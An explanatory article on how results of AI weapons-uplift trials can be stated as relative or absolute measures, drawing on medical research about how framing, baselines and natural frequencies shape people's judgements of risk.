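# Relative and absolute ways of reporting how much AI raises weapons risk

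## What does an uplift study measure, and in what ways can one result be stated?

An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with an AI model to how well similar people do it without one. Researchers have run such studies on programming, legal work, medicine and teaching. Weapons uplift studies test whether an AI model would help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and their results inform decisions about releasing models and about the safeguards around them. Most uplift studies are randomised controlled trials, the design used to test drugs, in which the organisers randomly assign each participant to an AI-assisted group or a control group.

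Uplift is the change in what people can do that comes from having the AI model. It can be zero or negative, since a trial may find that people did no better with the AI, or did worse. Because the word "uplift" suggests improvement, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for these trials, prefers the neutral statistical term "treatment effect".

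### Who takes part, and compared with whom

Nobody can recruit real attackers, so every weapons study relies on stand-ins. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviewees said that students and professionals differ from real attackers in their motives, incentives and constraints. Weapons studies often choose people with little training, since AI developers' safety frameworks mostly concern help for non-experts, but the amount of training varies considerably between studies. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Amazon that set both a minimum and a maximum. For biology, participants needed at least one completed college-level course in a field such as microbiology but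 could not have finished a degree in the subject. The AI developer Reflection AI chose people with less training for a trial described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), recruiting only those whose education was entirely outside science and engineering.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete a series of biological tasks in an equipped laboratory. They received objectives and safety training but no protocols. The control group could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, but the organisers blocked AI models on the laptops and the network. The AI-assisted group had the same websites plus current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The trial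 therefore measured what AI adds to internet access.

A study's comparator is whatever its control group may use, and it differs between studies. Some studies allow only basic internet search; others give the control group human experts or alternative software. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said of the effect that "it's always relative to something", and pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion before they had AI assistants. It is harder to keep AI out of the control group now that search engines include AI answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, mentions that some studies limit the control group to "2023 level online resources" for this reason, and warns that participants may use an AI model at home after hours. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted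 to occasional AI use; excluding them changed none of the conclusions. If the AI does help, wider use of it in the control group raises that group's success rate and makes the uplift look smaller than it is, whichever measure is used.

Reflection AI instead compared two AI models. Ten participants used its own model, Beam, ten used a rival model, Kimi K3, and nobody worked without AI. This design can show which model helps more, but it doesn't directly measure how much either adds to an ordinary search. Reflection AI nevertheless concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The results give this some support, because most people in both groups scored zero, and people who score zero with a model cannot have gained much from it. But the groups were very small, and if one person in ten scores above zero, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends past 40%.

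An uplift study needs a control group because some people who succeed with AI might have succeeded without it. If 6 of 100 people complete a task with an AI model, nobody can observe how many of those 6 would have completed it without the model, but a control group provides an estimate. Because participants are assigned at random, the two groups should be alike on average in talent and persistence, and a difference in their results that is too large to be explained by luck suggests that the AI had an effect. Testing the same people before and after they get the AI would be less reliable, since people also improve with practice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that writers use "baseline" both for a measurement before the treatment and for the control group. In what follows, the baseline is the success rate or risk without the AI model.

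### What counts as success

Hong and colleagues set a pass mark for each task, and assessors applied it without knowing each participant's group. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) also recorded a pass or a fail, in a small pilot that compared internet access alone with internet access plus ChatGPT. Other studies award points. In Reflection AI's trial, participants wrote a plan for a laboratory task in five hours, and an expert graded it against 14 weighted criteria.

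The standard measures count people who succeed, so they can be applied to points only after someone sets the score above which a plan counts as a success. Dividing one group's average points by the other's does not give a ratio of successes, and a single person can dominate the result. In Reflection AI's Kimi K3 group, one participant supplied about 85% of all the points.

A pass also covers only one task. Someone Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that finding no uplift on one route to a weapon does not rule out uplift on routes the study left out.

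### The measures and their formulas

In an invented example, 100 people attempt a task without AI and 2 succeed, while 100 others attempt it with AI and 6 succeed. The baseline success rate, p₀, is 0.02, and the AI-assisted rate, p₁, is 0.06. The table gives the common measures for this case and for a second one, in which the rates are 2 in a million and 6 in a million.

| Measure | Formula | 2 in 100 becomes 6 in 100 | 2 in a million becomes 6 in a million |
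|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio (relative uplift) | p₁ ÷ p₀ | 3 | 3 |
| Percentage increase | (p₁ ÷ p₀ − 1) × 100% | 200% | 200% |
| Risk difference (absolute uplift) | p₁ − p₀ | 4 percentage points | 0.0004 percentage points |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)] | about 3.1 | about 3.0 |
| Number needed to treat | 1 ÷ (p₁ − p₀) | 25 | 250,000 |

The names come from medicine, where, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains, "risk" means the probability of an outcome. In an uplift study, the outcome is that the participant succeeds. The risk ratio is the AI-assisted success rate divided by the baseline rate. The percentage increase expresses the same comparison as a change from the baseline, so a success rate that triples has increased by 200%. Some readers may mistake a 200% increase for a doubling.

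The number needed to treat is the reciprocal of the risk difference. In an uplift study, it is the number of people who must be given access to the AI model, whether or not they use it much, for one more of them to succeed. In the invented example the number is 25, because 25 people with AI would produce 1.5 successes on average and 25 people without it would produce 0.5. In their main analysis, Hong and colleagues counted the 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions as not completing the tasks, so their rates describe people who were offered AI, including those who made little use of it. When a treatment makes a bad outcome more likely, medical writers call the risk difference the "absolute risk increase" and the number needed to treat the "number needed to harm", as *Trials in adult critical care that show increased mortality* does. From the public's point of view, these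 terms suit an uplift study better, because a participant's success represents a danger to other people.

Odds need more explanation. The odds of success are the successes divided by the failures: 6 to 94 with AI and 2 to 98 without it. Dividing the first by the second gives about 3.1. A little algebra shows how this relates to the risk ratio:

odds ratio = risk ratio × (1 − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₁)

When success is more likely with AI, the last factor is greater than 1, so the odds ratio is larger than the risk ratio. The gap is negligible when outcomes are rare, which is why *Interpreting Risk and Impact Measures in Nursing Research* treats the odds ratio as an approximation to the risk ratio for infrequent events. The gap is large when outcomes are common. If AI raised success from 20% to 60%, the risk ratio would still be 3, but the odds ratio would be 6. Reading that 6 as "six times as likely"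 would double the apparent effect, a mistake that *What every urologist should know about surgical trials Part II* warns surgeons about. Odds ratios are still used because some statistical models produce them directly. Hong and colleagues compared success rates using risk ratios, and used an odds ratio to compare how far people got through the steps of each task.

Stating a result on a different scale does not strengthen the evidence. Six successes against two, in groups of 100, would be weak evidence in a real trial. An approximate 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.6 to 14.5, so the result is consistent with the AI having made no difference or having worsened performance.

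### Percent and percentage points

A rise from 2% to 6% is a rise of 4 percentage points. Strictly, "a rise of 4%" means a rise of 4% of the starting figure, which would take the rate from 2% to 2.08%.

Even people who teach risk communication write "percent" when they mean "percentage points". *Chances and risks in medical risk communication* (Hoffrage and Koller, 2015) uses breast cancer screening to show how much relative and absolute measures can differ. Over twenty years, 4 in 200 women die of the disease without screening and 3 in 200 die with it. The relative reduction is 25%, and the absolute reduction is one death per 200 women screened, which the paper prints as "0.5%" instead of 0.5 percentage points. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* (Zacher, Berger-Höger and colleagues, 2022) also calls a fall from 10% to 5% an absolute reduction of "5%" and a relative reduction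 of 50%. Both papers explain the calculation, so their readers can recover the meaning, but a headline writer who takes the figure out of context probably won't.

### Why a ratio needs its baseline

The first two rows of the table are identical in both columns. If AI triples the success rate, the increase could be one extra success per 25 people or one per 250,000, and a reader can't tell which from the tripling alone. Zacher and colleagues cite a 1995 British warning that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of dangerous blood clots by 100%. The percentage was correct, since the risk had risen from 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000, but a rise from 1 in 7 to 2 in 7 would also be 100%.

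A difference reported without its baseline also leaves out information, though less. An increase of four percentage points could be a tripling, from 2% to 6%, or a slight improvement, from 50% to 54%. Readers need the baseline to judge whether AI has changed the nature of the task, but not to know how many more people succeed.

One reasonable argument for ratios is that some treatments have roughly the same relative effect on everybody, whatever their starting risk. Zacher and colleagues cite statins, which cut the risk of a first heart attack by about 20% across groups whose risks differ widely. A 10% risk falls to 8% and a 1% risk falls to 0.8%, so the absolute benefit is ten times smaller in the second group, but a doctor can apply the ratio from the trial to a new patient. If AI assistance worked this way, a risk ratio measured on students would apply to people with other baselines. That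 assumption needs its own evidence, because an AI model may help a beginner with vocabulary and a trained biologist with troubleshooting, and there is no obvious reason for the two ratios to agree. Even where the ratio does apply, calculating the new group's level of risk requires its baseline.

The simplest remedy is to report both success rates, because every measure in the table can be calculated from them. Reporting the baseline and any one of the measures is also enough. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* says that the CONSORT guidelines for reporting randomised trials recommend giving relative and absolute measures together.

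### Task success, attack probability and expected deaths

The measures above are scales for comparing two numbers. In discussions of AI and weapons, those numbers can be values of at least three quantities. Task success, which an uplift study observes, is the share of participants who pass a defined test. Attack probability is the chance that an attack of a defined kind succeeds within a stated period, usually a year. Expected deaths are the probability of each outcome multiplied by its deaths, summed over all outcomes.

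Each of these quantities can also be reported in relative or absolute terms. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the yearly attack probability rises from 2 in a million to 6 in a million and that any such attack would kill 10,000 people. The attack probability has tripled, or risen by 4 in a million. Expected deaths have also tripled, from 0.02 to 0.06 a year, an increase of 0.04 a year. Expected deaths are an average rather than a forecast for any one year, since nobody would die in nearly every year and 10,000 people would die in a very rare one. The sentence "AI triples the risk" gives no baseline and doesn't specify what tripled, which could be the attack probability, expected deaths, or the number of students in the earlier example, which rose from 2 in 100 to 6.

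Going from one quantity to the next requires assumptions that no uplift study tests. Reflection AI says its own trial does not capture laboratory skill, access to materials, or whether the plans would work in practice. Gupta and colleagues estimate quantities closer to the attack itself. Their technical experts give each step of a plan a probability of success, then separately judge how likely the whole plan is to lead to the delivery of a weapon and to mass casualties. A second panel estimates the chance that security forces would intervene. Judging the whole plan separately is useful because a plan can be sound at most of its steps and still be hopeless overall. But these are experts' estimates of what would happen if somebody carried out the plan, and a yearly attack probability also depends on how many people try.

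A risk ratio of 3 for task success implies a risk ratio of 3 for attack probability only if attack probability is proportional to success at that task and AI changes nothing else, such as the number of attempts. Even then, the risk difference would be smaller for attack probability than for task success, because attackers must also overcome other obstacles. Estimating expected deaths also requires an assumption about how many people each attack would kill with and without AI. If AI made attacks deadlier as well as more likely, expected deaths would rise by a larger factor than attack probability.

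## How do relative and absolute figures change what people decide?

People usually judge a treatment's effect to be larger when they read it as a ratio than when they read it in percentage points, and more of them accept the treatment. Researchers have seen this in patients, doctors and members of British health authorities. Nearly all of the evidence is medical, and most of it concerns treatments that lower a risk, whereas in an uplift study researchers test whether AI raises one. Researchers also know much more about which figures persuade people than about which help them decide well.

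### Experiments on patients and health professionals

The main review of this research is *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, which Elie Akl and colleagues wrote in 2011 for Cochrane, a network of researchers who review medical evidence. They found 35 studies, with 83 comparisons between ways of stating the same risk or risk reduction. The table gives their pooled results for risk reductions, with 95% confidence intervals. A positive number means the format named first in the row scored higher.

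| Formats compared | Understanding | Perceived size of the effect | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction and absolute reduction | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Relative reduction and number needed to treat | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |
| Absolute reduction and number needed to treat | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |

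The numbers are standardised mean differences, meaning the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, 0.66 means the average person who read the relative reduction was more persuaded than about 75% of those who read the absolute reduction. For perceived size, the difference is 0.41 and the equivalent percentage is about 66%.

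The result for persuasiveness is more certain than the one for perceived size. Its confidence interval is narrow, and it barely changed when the Cochrane reviewers kept only the high-quality comparisons, while the interval for perceived size almost reaches zero. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality, partly because results varied between studies and partly because the studies measured substitutes for the outcomes that matter; none recorded what people went on to do. Perceived size and persuasiveness also don't always rise together. People thought an absolute reduction looked larger than the equivalent number needed to treat, but found it hardly any more persuasive.

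Medical training doesn't seem to protect people from the effect. The Cochrane review found no overall difference between health professionals and consumers. An earlier meta-analysis of 31 experiments found smaller effects among physicians, but other features of the studies largely accounted for this. The effect varied a good deal between experiments, and how researchers worded the relative and absolute statements explained much of the variation. No single figure can therefore describe how much larger a ratio makes an effect look.

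*Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking* describes an experiment in which general practitioners were far more willing to take a medication when its benefit was given in relative rather than absolute terms. The doctors imagined being a 55-year-old woman who could take the medication for ten years. When told it would lower the risk of cardiovascular death by 50%, 90 of 132 (68%) said they would take it. When told it would raise the chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, 25 of 136 (18%) said they would. In a second example, about a 60-year-old man with at least two risk factors, the corresponding figures were 86% and 16%.

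These doctors were responding to more than the change in scale. The second wording also described survival instead of death and gave the baseline, which the first omitted. A doctor who declines a drug after learning that 98 of 100 similar patients will be fine without it may be using new information well.

### The statin trial

Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions*, asked whether people's decisions matched what they cared about. They recruited 2,978 adults online, mostly from North America and Norway, and told them to imagine that they had high cholesterol and that a doctor had offered them statins, which would mean taking a pill every day and paying $50 a month.

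Before learning how well the pills worked, participants used 100-point scales to rate how hard it would be on them to get coronary heart disease, to pay for treatment and to take the pills. The researchers subtracted the last two ratings from the first, so a high score meant that someone cared a lot about avoiding the disease and little about the burden of treatment.

Each participant then saw the benefit in one of six formats, assigned at random. All six described the same benefit from statins, a 30% cut in ten-year risk, from 6% to 4.2%. After deciding whether to take the pills, participants saw all six formats and chose the one they liked best.

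| Format | What it states | Chose statins | Liked this format best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction | The percentage by which statins lower the risk | 74% | 30% |
| Absolute reduction | The fall in percentage points | 51% | 5% |
| Number needed to treat | How many people must take statins for one of them to avoid the disease | 55% | 10% |
| Event rates | The percentages who get the disease with and without statins | 53% | 20% |
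| Tablets needed to take | How many tablets people must take for one person to avoid the disease | 55% | 3% |
| Counts of people | How many people get the disease with and without statins | 52% | 31% |

The five absolute formats led to nearly the same decisions, but the relative reduction persuaded about 20 more people in every 100 to accept statins, whatever their values were. For participants who cared less about the disease, relative to the treatment, than three quarters of the group did, the statistical model predicts that 66% would accept statins after reading the relative figure and 46% after reading an absolute one. For those who cared more than three quarters of the group did, the predictions are 84% and 63%.

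In those predictions, the format affected people's decisions more than a considerable difference in their stated values did. With an absolute format, moving from the lower to the upper quartile of values raised acceptance by about 16 percentage points. Switching from the absolute to the relative format raised it by 20 or 21 points.

People shown the relative figure still acted on their values. In all six groups, those who cared more about heart disease were more likely to choose statins, and this link was at least as strong in the relative group as in the others. The relative figure seems to have lowered the level of concern at which people chose statins. Carling and colleagues could not show which level was right, because a person's ratings can't be used to determine whether a benefit of 1.8 percentage points justifies taking pills for ten years.

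They nevertheless suggested that counts of people, which they call natural frequencies, may be the best choice, because people who saw counts were more satisfied with the information and more likely to say they understood it well (86%, compared with 78% for the relative reduction and 73% for the absolute reduction). But people can think they understand a figure when they don't, and the trial did not test comprehension.

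The participants were also unusually well educated (63% had at least 17 years of education), and the decision was hypothetical. Recruitment stopped at about 500 people per group, short of the planned 750 to 800. This matters little for the large difference between 74% and the low fifties, but a larger trial might have found differences between the absolute formats, which this one found equivalent.

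### People who allocate public money

An uplift study's most important readers are officials and executives, who decide on behalf of other people. The closest known test is a British survey, *Evidence based purchasing*. Fahey, Griffiths and Peters (1995) sent a questionnaire to 182 executive and non-executive members of 13 health authorities and similar bodies. The members rated their willingness to fund two programmes, breast cancer screening by mammography and rehabilitation for heart patients. The questionnaire presented the same research results in four ways: as a relative reduction, an absolute reduction, the proportion of patients who stayed free of the event, and the number needed to treat.

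Both programmes scored significantly higher when the results appeared as relative reductions. The gap was wider for mammography, whose outcome is rarer. This is to be expected, since a given relative reduction corresponds to a smaller absolute change when the outcome is rarer. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013), a guide for designers of patient information, similarly notes that relative reductions seem larger than absolute ones, particularly when the baseline is small. Weapons attacks are far rarer than deaths from breast cancer, so the choice of scale may matter even more in reports about them. That is an extrapolation, though, and the two programmes in the survey differed in more than the rarity of the outcome.

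The health authority members were stating preferences on a questionnaire and had no budget to divide. Still, the research results behind each programme were identical in every format, so the members' scores depended partly on wording. The Cochrane reviewers say none of their 35 studies involved policy makers, so they either left this survey out or classified its participants differently.

There is little later evidence on officials. In *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population*, Riera, Latorraca and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 studies and documents published since 2000, but did not assess the studies' quality. They list reporting absolute rather than relative risks among the strategies that appeared to help. But their evidence about number formats comes from the Cochrane review, so advice to managers still rests largely on experiments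 with patients and clinicians.

In the medical experiments, an effect that looked larger made people more willing to accept or pay for a treatment, whereas for someone deciding whether to release an AI model, an uplift effect that looks larger is a reason for caution. If the same psychology applies, reporting that AI tripled the success rate would make readers more inclined to restrict a model than reporting a rise of four percentage points. No experiment described here has tested this.

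### The contraceptive pill warning

In a well-known case from 1995, women in Britain heard a warning that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of life-threatening blood clots by 100%. The absolute increase was from 1 case per 7,000 women to 2.

Zacher and colleagues say the announcement frightened women and led to the pill's withdrawal, that abortions after unwanted pregnancies then increased, and that people came to distrust oral contraceptives. They blame the relative figure and doubt the absolute one would have caused a similar reaction.

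The two risk figures are much better supported than this account of what followed. Zacher and colleagues give no numbers for the rise in abortions, and a rise alone would not establish their explanation. We would also need to know how many women stopped taking the pill because of the warning, and how many of those would have continued if they had heard "one more case in 7,000". Every woman in Britain was exposed to the same announcement, so no control group heard the absolute figure. Some women would probably have stopped even after hearing that figure, because the warning was official and concerned a life-threatening condition.

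The experiments make it plausible that the ratio made things worse, but they don't show by how much. A warning may also have been needed, even if this one was badly worded. If a million women were taking the newer pills, one extra case per 7,000 would mean about 143 more life-threatening clots, which a drug regulator could hardly ignore.

### Does a more persuasive figure mislead?

Relative figures can persuade people without misleading them, though writers on risk often conclude from these experiments that such figures mislead. A figure misleads people if it leaves them with a false belief, or if it leads them to a decision they would reject with fuller information. For example, someone who reads "30% lower risk" and thinks that 30 of every 100 patients will benefit has a false belief, but someone who knows that the risk falls from 6% to 4.2% and still finds the ratio impressive does not.

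The evidence on understanding is weaker than the evidence on persuasion. Trevena and colleagues write that relative figures reduce understanding compared with absolute ones. The Cochrane review's pooled estimate of the difference is close to zero, with an interval wide enough to allow a moderate advantage for either format. Part of the difficulty is that what counts as understanding depends on the question. Readers can tell from a ratio alone which of two drugs works better against the same disease, because both start from the same baseline, but they also need to know the baseline to say how many patients a drug will help. Readers in the Cochrane review understood the number needed to treat less well than both other formats, so an absolute measure is not necessarily easy to understand.

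The statin trial offers a better argument that the relative figure misled people. Participants who saw event rates or counts learned the risk both with and without statins, so they could have worked out every other measure. Only 52% or 53% of them chose the pills, about the same as in the other groups shown absolute figures. If the decisions of people who saw both risks are the standard, the relative figure led about a fifth of its readers to choose differently than they would have with fuller information.

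That standard is open to challenge. People who see 6% and 4.2% have the information to calculate the ratio, but they are more likely to subtract than to divide, and may never notice that the risk has fallen by almost a third. More of them might have accepted if someone had pointed this out.

In *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, Brown and de Barra (2023) argue that health communicators who give only a relative figure may fall short of honesty even when every number is correct. Their argument is moral and doesn't depend on comprehension scores. It starts from the philosopher Miller's account of honesty, which requires people not to intentionally distort the facts as they see them. A relative figure given alone often makes a small effect appear large, and the reader cannot tell from it what the actual risk is.

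Brown and de Barra also describe "mismatched reporting", in which a writer gives benefits as ratios and harms as absolute numbers. For example, a US task force reported that a bowel cancer screening test reduced the risk of death by 59%, and that it perforated the bowel in about 1 of every 1,000 to 10,000 examinations. They cite research that found such mismatches in about half of the cancer screening guidelines examined. A company could do the same by advertising that its AI model doubles a scientist's output while reporting that the model's weapons uplift is a fraction of a percentage point.

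The comparison of benefits and harms is, I think, where relative figures fail most clearly, whether or not anybody intends to deceive.

Suppose a drug halves a 2% risk of death and doubles a 0.1% risk of an equally fatal side effect. The two effects look equal in relative terms, but in absolute terms the drug prevents ten deaths for every one it causes. The Cochrane reviewers make the same point when they advise against reporting relative values alone, and it holds however readers react to either format.

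### Can an absolute figure make a serious risk look negligible?

The experiment on general practitioners suggests how the choice of figure can change a decision. Few of the doctors wanted an increase from 98% to 99% in the chance of avoiding cardiovascular death, which sounds trivial. But among 100,000 patients like the one described, it would mean 1,000 deaths instead of 2,000.

If the yearly probability of an attack rises from 2 in a million to 6 in a million, the chance of a year without one falls from 99.9998% to 99.9994%. Most readers will take both percentages to mean that almost certainly nothing will happen. The figures are right, but they leave out how many people an attack would kill. A probability that is negligible for a minor accident may not be negligible for a mass-casualty attack.

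An absolute figure also depends on choices the reader may not notice, such as whose risk it describes. A change of one in 7,000 is small for a woman choosing a contraceptive but considerable for the regulator of a drug that a million women take. Brown and de Barra criticise a British health website for telling women that breast screening saves around 1,300 lives a year, because a woman can't use that figure to work out her own chance of benefiting. They accept that the total could be useful to a policy maker comparing screening programmes.

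Writers also choose the period that an absolute figure covers. *Relative risk reduction is not enough* (Zaitoon, Abdul-Ghani and DeFronzo, 2026) argues that trials of heart and kidney drugs should routinely report absolute effects, but notes that these effects vary with the length of follow-up, the definition of the outcome and the patients' baseline risk. In the attack example, an increase of 4 in a million per year becomes about 40 in a million over ten years if nothing else changes, while the ratio stays at 3. A writer could therefore choose the one-year figure to reassure people or the ten-year figure to alarm them.

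Averages can also hide a large effect. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* describes a hypothetical treatment that cuts everyone's risk by 25%. Over the whole trial, the risk falls from 8% to 6%, so doctors must treat 50 people for one to benefit. But the number is only 20 for high-risk patients, and it is 100 for the typical patient.

An uplift study could have the same problem. Suppose AI doubles everyone's chance of completing a task, and three quarters of the participants start at 1% while the rest, who are more skilled, start at 9%. The overall success rate rises from 3% to 6%, an absolute uplift of three percentage points, but the skilled participants' uplift is nine points. If real attackers resemble the skilled participants, the overall figure understates the effect on attackers by a factor of three, although the risk ratio of 2 is correct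 for everyone.

Absolute figures are more useful than relative ones for deciding whether a risk is worth taking, because only absolute figures measure how much harm to expect. But it would be a mistake to treat absolute figures as neutral and ratios as slanted, because the experiments only compare formats with each other. Showing that a format is neutral would require knowing how worried people ought to be and finding that the format makes them about that worried.

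### What happens when the baseline accompanies the ratio?

Giving the baseline with a ratio lets readers work out the absolute change, but the ratio may still make that change seem larger. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed 101 studies of how lay people respond to differences between health risks. In one study that they rated highly credible, people already had the percentages for before and after treatment, and adding the relative reduction still made the treatment seem more effective.

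Benda and colleagues call the evidence that relative differences raise perceived effectiveness "strong", but their grading rules allow that label for as few as two credible findings that agree, and here there are exactly two. Only one of them concerns adding a ratio to both percentages. That finding is plausible, because the ratio draws attention to a comparison many readers wouldn't make for themselves, but it needs repeating, ideally with officials.

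Even without a ratio, the way a writer presents the baseline can change how people react to a risk. A writer can give the two risks side by side, as in "10 of 100 people without the drug and 13 of 100 with it", or give the baseline and then the increase, as in "10 of 100 people, and 3 more with the drug". Two studies of side effects found that people were less concerned by the second version, and Benda and colleagues rate this evidence as moderate. Trevena and colleagues describe the same effect and suggest that the second version draws attention to how small the change is compared with the total.

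Charts can have a similar effect. Benda and colleagues found in five studies or parts of studies that people perceive a larger difference when a chart shows only those affected than when it also shows everyone who is not. If an uplift study found that 2 in 100 people succeeded without AI and 6 in 100 succeeded with it, a chart showing only the 2 and the 6 would probably look more alarming than one that also showed the 98 and the 94 who failed.

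The same uplift result could therefore appear as "2 of 100 without AI and 6 of 100 with it", as "2 of 100, and 4 more with AI", or as "three times as many, up from 2 of 100 to 6". All three give the same information. Judging by the health studies, the second version would cause less concern than the first, and the third would make the effect seem larger. Benda and colleagues recorded how large or worrying people found a difference and left accuracy to a companion review, so these results don't show which wording gives the most accurate impression.

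## Do natural frequencies make small risks easier to understand?

Natural frequencies help people combine a risk with new evidence, such as a test result. There is much less reason to think they help people understand a single small risk, which is what most statements about AI and weapons contain. A natural frequency states a risk as a count of cases in a stated group, such as 10 of 1,000 women, and counts any subgroups within that same group. Most of this research uses problems that have a correct answer, so it can test accuracy, which experiments on persuasion usually don't.

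### A screening test in percentages and in counts

The best-known example comes from Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*. A woman of forty has a positive mammogram at a routine screening, and the reader must work out how likely she is to have breast cancer. In percentages, the facts are:

- 1% of women her age who attend screening have breast cancer.
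- 80% of women with breast cancer test positive.
- 9.6% of women without breast cancer also test positive.

The answer comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The reader multiplies each test result by the share of women it applies to, then divides the true positives by all the positives:

(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ [(0.01 × 0.80) + (0.99 × 0.096)] ≈ 0.008 ÷ 0.103 ≈ 7.8%

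When asked how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer, most people guess far too high. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite an earlier study in which 95 of 100 physicians put the answer between 70% and 80%, which is close to the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive.

In counts, the problem starts with 1,000 women, 10 of whom have breast cancer. Of those 10, 8 test positive. Of the other 990, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again 7.8%.

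With counts, the reader doesn't have to multiply. The 80% applies to a very small group of women and the 9.6% to a very large one, so a reader given percentages has to allow for the sizes of the groups before comparing them. The 8 and the 95 already reflect those sizes because both are counted from the same 1,000 women. The reader only has to add them and work out what share of the total the 8 make up.

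Whole numbers alone don't have this effect. A writer could say that 800 of 1,000 women with cancer test positive, as do 96 of 1,000 women without it. Both figures are counts, but they come from separate groups of 1,000, so a reader who adds them as before will conclude that 800 of the 896 women who test positive, or 89%, have cancer.

People can make the same mistake with uplift trials, because the organisers decide how many people go into each group. In the earlier example, 2 of 100 people succeed without AI and 6 of 100 succeed with it. AI users account for 6 of the 8 successes in the trial, but they would account for the same share of successful attackers only if half of all those who try have an AI model. If 1,000 people try and only 100 of them have one, the same success rates give 6 successes with AI and 18 without it, so AI users account for 6 of 24 successes, or a quarter.

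### How many people find the right answer?

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 such problems to 60 students at the University of Salzburg. An answer counted as correct only if it was right to within rounding and the student's notes showed a valid method. Students solved 16% of the problems stated in percentages and 46% of those stated in counts. When the problems included some of the intermediate results, students solved 28% and 50%.

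A smaller study with 15 students tested whether it helps to write "1% of women" instead of "the probability is 1%". The change didn't help, as students used a valid method in 60 of 540 answers with "1% of women" and in 66 of 540 with "the probability is 1%".

Other researchers have mostly found lower success rates. The main meta-analysis, which Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs published in 2017, covers 35 studies and 9,611 participants. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, give its estimates of how many people solve a problem correctly:

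| Format | Without a visual aid | With a visual aid |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 4% | 26% |
| Natural frequencies | 24% | 47% |

Using counts instead of probabilities raises success by 20 percentage points, but about three quarters of people still get the answer wrong. Adding a diagram to the probabilities helps about as much as switching to counts, and doing both helps most. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), an early report on the meta-analysis, also found that the advantage of counts shrank when both formats came with diagrams.

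Many people fail even when they are given the counts, partly because they don't use them. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, examined people's errors and found that many had turned the counts back into probabilities and then struggled with the harder calculation. Others have trouble with the arithmetic. According to *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, some people can't or won't do the single addition that the usual problem requires, and performance drops sharply when a problem needs more than one operation. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* similarly found that counts helped only when the problem took a single step and the question was in the same format as the data.

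Training can produce much better results. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes 160 gynaecologists, of whom 21% gave the right answer from probabilities and 87% did after learning to translate probabilities into natural frequencies. That improvement reflects the teaching as well as the format, and officials who read a report on an AI model won't have had the training. Lessons in counts seem to last longer than lessons in the formula. Fenwick and colleagues describe an experiment in which people taught the formula fell from about 60% correct to about 20% after five weeks, while people taught to use counts stayed at a high level. But when the researchers offered rewards for good performance, people taught the formula stayed at about 70% correct, so motivation explains some of the difference.

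### Counting or visible subgroups?

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage explained their result by evolution. They argued that the mind is suited to counts because people and other animals learned about risks by meeting cases one at a time, while percentages are a recent invention. They compared a person given percentages to a pocket calculator that can multiply but would produce nonsense if given numbers in the wrong notation.

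Critics proposed a simpler explanation, the nested-sets account. On this account, counts help because they make it easy to see that the 8 women with cancer are part of the 103 with a positive test, and any format that shows this should work as well. Some of the experiments that Fenwick and colleagues review support the critics. In one, students learned to solve the problems with diagrams, some worded as frequencies and others as chances. Both groups improved greatly, to between 64% and 74% correct, and the analysis favoured the view that the wording made no difference. In two others, more lifelike icons in a diagram didn't improve reasoning, although the evolutionary account suggests that pictures of separate, countable people might.

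Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that their theory already included the subgroup structure, because counts taken from a single group always have it. In *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning* (1999), they wrote that nobody still disputed the benefit of frequencies and that the debate was now about its cause and limits. The experiments suggest that much of the benefit comes from making the subgroups visible. It is hard to test whether people also evolved a special ability to handle counts, because a good set of counts always shows the subgroups too.

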